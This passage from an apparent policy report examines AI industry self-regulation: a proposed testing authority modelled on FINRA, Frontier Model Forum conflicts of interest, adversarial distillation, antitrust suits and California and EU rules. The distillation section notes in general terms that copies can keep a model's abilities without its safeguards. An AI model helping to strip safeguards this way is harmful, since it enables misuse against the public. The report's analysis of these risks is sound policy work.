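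Without a federal role, the authority would differ greatly from its model, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private organisation, but US law requires most brokers who deal with the public to join it. It can fine or expel them, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees it and approves its rules. A broker that resigns from FINRA loses much of its business, whereas an AI developer could leave a voluntary authority and continue to sell its models, unless it had signed a contract with penalties or its customers insisted on certification.

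The authority would also decide which models need assessment. The unnamed sources did not expect it to cover Meta or many open-model developers in the first round, though it could do so later if their models became capable enough. Its definition could affect which companies have to pay for tests before selling a product, while the FMF's definition of a frontier model affects which companies may join the FMF.

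The possible scientific advisers include Beth Barnes, METR's founder, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and advises CAISI. The sources said the group had not yet approached everyone on its list. Christiano's two positions illustrate how hard it may be to find experts with no ties to the companies or the government's own testers.

### The conflict of interest

The companies that write a definition also do the work of meeting it. If they set a threshold too high, they can release more models with fewer safeguards. They can also gain from a strict rule if it is harder for their rivals to meet. Either can happen without bad faith, because people tend to find arguments more convincing when the conclusion suits them.

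This concern dates from the day the founders announced the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), when Confino (2023), in *Microsoft, Google, and OpenAI just became charter members of what may be*, described it as a trade organisation that would help craft new rules and suggested that it could be the AI industry's first real lobby. The FMF's *Our mission* rules out lobbying, and Meserole told Congress that he would not advocate specific policy measures. But in the same testimony he also asked for clearer guidance on competition law and advised policymakers to strengthen existing channels for sharing information rather than create new ones.

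The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) can influence rules without lobbying for a particular bill. In May 2026, it recommended that governments define reportable incidents with input from the companies that would have to report them. These companies know what their records can show, so their advice would be useful, but they also have a reason to prefer a definition that covers few of their own incidents.

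### Adversarial distillation

The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (February 2026) covers a threat to both public safety and the profits of the Forum's members. Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers use it to make smaller and cheaper versions of their own models. The Forum calls it adversarial when malicious people copy a model's abilities through covert or indirect access, often in breach of the developer's terms of use.

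The safety argument is that the student can learn the teacher's abilities without its safeguards. A gang with such a copy could get help attacking a water company without needing a jailbreak. Meserole added that state-linked hackers could use distilled models against the United States, and that anyone can misuse such a model once it is released openly. The commercial argument is that a rival can get some of the benefit of an expensive model without paying to develop it.

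Three invented cases help to separate the two concerns.

| Case | Danger to the public | Commercial harm | Adversarial, as the FMF describes it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A gang secretly copies a model's hacking ability and leaves out the safeguards | High | Some | Yes |
| A rival secretly copies a model's skill at translation and adds strong safeguards | Low | High | Probably |
| Someone trains a hacking tool on an open model whose licence permits it | High | Little | No, because it is authorised |

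In the last two cases, the Frontier Model Forum draws the line based more on whether the developer permits the activity than on how dangerous it is. The wording leaves some doubt, because the Forum says only that adversarial distillation "often" breaks a developer's terms. But it calls the practice a concern "particularly" when the purpose is malicious, which suggests that the term covers other purposes too. The abilities it lists as targets include general reasoning and mathematics, which are valuable to almost any competitor.

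How the companies used the idea also supports the commercial reading. In April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's parent company announced they would share information through the FMF about Chinese attempts to copy their models. FDD's *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026) describes the aim as detecting and reporting theft of proprietary information. The label may also matter legally, because members can use information shared under the FMF's agreement only for safety and security. They therefore benefit if unauthorised copying counts as a security threat rather than just a loss of business.

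IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* offers independent support for the safety reading. It argues that Chinese companies are trying to distil leading American models into competing ones, some of which could have military uses, and that the industry's own defences are not enough. A company can also profit from solving a real problem. Banks, for example, save money by preventing fraud, which also benefits their customers.

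The safety interpretation would be easier to accept if someone measured what a copy loses. A copy learns from the original model's outputs, which include refusals, so it might learn to refuse some requests too, unless the copier filters refusals out or asks only questions the original will answer. A developer could test this by distilling its own model in several ways and comparing how often the copies refuse harmful requests.

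On present evidence, the safety concern about distillation is convincing for abilities such as advanced hacking, but much weaker for general skills with no clear route to severe harm. The FMF could therefore treat distillation as a frontier risk only when the copied abilities would cross a capability threshold, and leave other copying to contract and intellectual property law.

The same mixture of motives affects whether developers show a model's written reasoning. The FMF notes that developers usually hide the full reasoning from users and that people who want to copy a model try to extract it. Hiding it protects the developer's business but leaves outsiders with less evidence about how the model behaves.

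### Objections to self-regulation

Stan reports that Bill Gates and the former Meta executive Nick Clegg criticised self-regulation in September 2026. One person who had worked with the FMF told The Information that a new organisation might not solve the problem, because companies and policymakers sometimes create organisations in response to public worry. The FMF's history gives this objection some weight, because three of its four founders now want a second body for standards even though they have had a forum for standards since 2023.

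Supporters can reply that the companies have the expertise, since they own the models and employ many of the people who know how to test them. Hassabis also argued that large-scale testing would need substantial money to attract talented staff and pay for computing. Both are good reasons for companies to supply staff, access and funding, but neither requires them to control the standards, just as airlines help accident investigators understand their aircraft without deciding what caused the crash.

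Another reply is that an industry body can act faster than a legislature. This is probably true when the members agree, but the FMF has been slow to respond publicly to the break-ins of July 2026. The best reply is that no comprehensive federal rules exist, so without an industry body there may be no common standard at all. That justifies a voluntary body as a temporary measure, but it would be a poor reason to delay a law once Congress was ready to pass one.

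Developers outside the group have a different complaint. Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. Gomez runs a competitor, so he has an interest too, but he accepts that AI needs guardrails and objects to who writes them. Even a neutral standard can favour large companies. If testing costs $20 million a year, that is 0.04% of revenue for a company with sales of $50 billion and 20% for one with $100 million.

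Open-model developers could face a further barrier if the authority assumed that every company can monitor its users or withdraw a model. Some barriers would be justified, because a dangerous model does the same damage whatever the size of its developer. Anthropic's policy recommends sparing smaller developers unnecessary work. The authority could go further by letting smaller developers vote on its standards before it applies any to them.

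### Competition law

Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to limit what they sell. If three companies agree to delay every model until it passes a test, customers get safer products but may wait longer and pay more. The agreement's legality could depend on how it works and whether the companies could achieve the same safety with less restriction.

The companies are already being sued over a looser kind of cooperation. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for slower AI development, and OpenAI's Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Hassabis supported the idea. Six days later, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging that these public statements amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors, the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). Amodei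 had asked the government for a narrow waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said safety work did not need to wait for one.

The lawsuit is about slowing development rather than sharing definitions. A common definition of uplift is much easier to defend than a common release date, because each company can still decide what to sell and when. The planned authority would fall between the two, since its tests could delay products. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts who responded opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance would let companies exchange test results and warnings without giving them general permission to coordinate.

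### What the laws add

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it. A developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation.

*Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment's study of the law, explains the idea behind it. Companies have much of the expertise, so they design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, and public bodies check their claims. New York and Illinois have adopted similar approaches. The state sets the level of harm that counts as catastrophic, but companies still choose most of the thresholds and tests.

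A company can also keep its legal duties separate from its broader promises. Anthropic has a Frontier Compliance Framework for laws such as SB 53, while its Responsible Scaling Policy is voluntary. The voluntary policy uses "catastrophic risk" to mean the most severe harms, such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems, rather than harms that meet a statutory threshold. Because the documents are separate, Anthropic could drop its promise to pause from the voluntary policy without breaking a commitment in the compliance framework. This separation lets a company promise more than the law requires, but it also gives the company a reason to put its most demanding promises in a voluntary document that no regulator can enforce.

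The EU goes further on what a framework must cover. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. Developers that sign the code of practice must write a framework that covers the code's four named risks, follow it and give it to the European Commission. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). For a company with $50 billion in turnover, the maximum fine would be $1.5 billion, or 1,500 times California's maximum for one violation.

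These laws make it harder for a company to publish a definition and then ignore it. They do less to prevent a company from choosing a weak definition, especially if the regulator lacks the staff to challenge it. *Trust but Verify* recommends that California strengthen its capacity for evaluation. If the state relied on auditors accredited by the planned authority, the companies would have helped choose their own auditors. California could avoid this by setting the auditors' qualifications itself, or by requiring a public agency to approve the authority's rules, as the Securities and Exchange Commission approves FINRA's.
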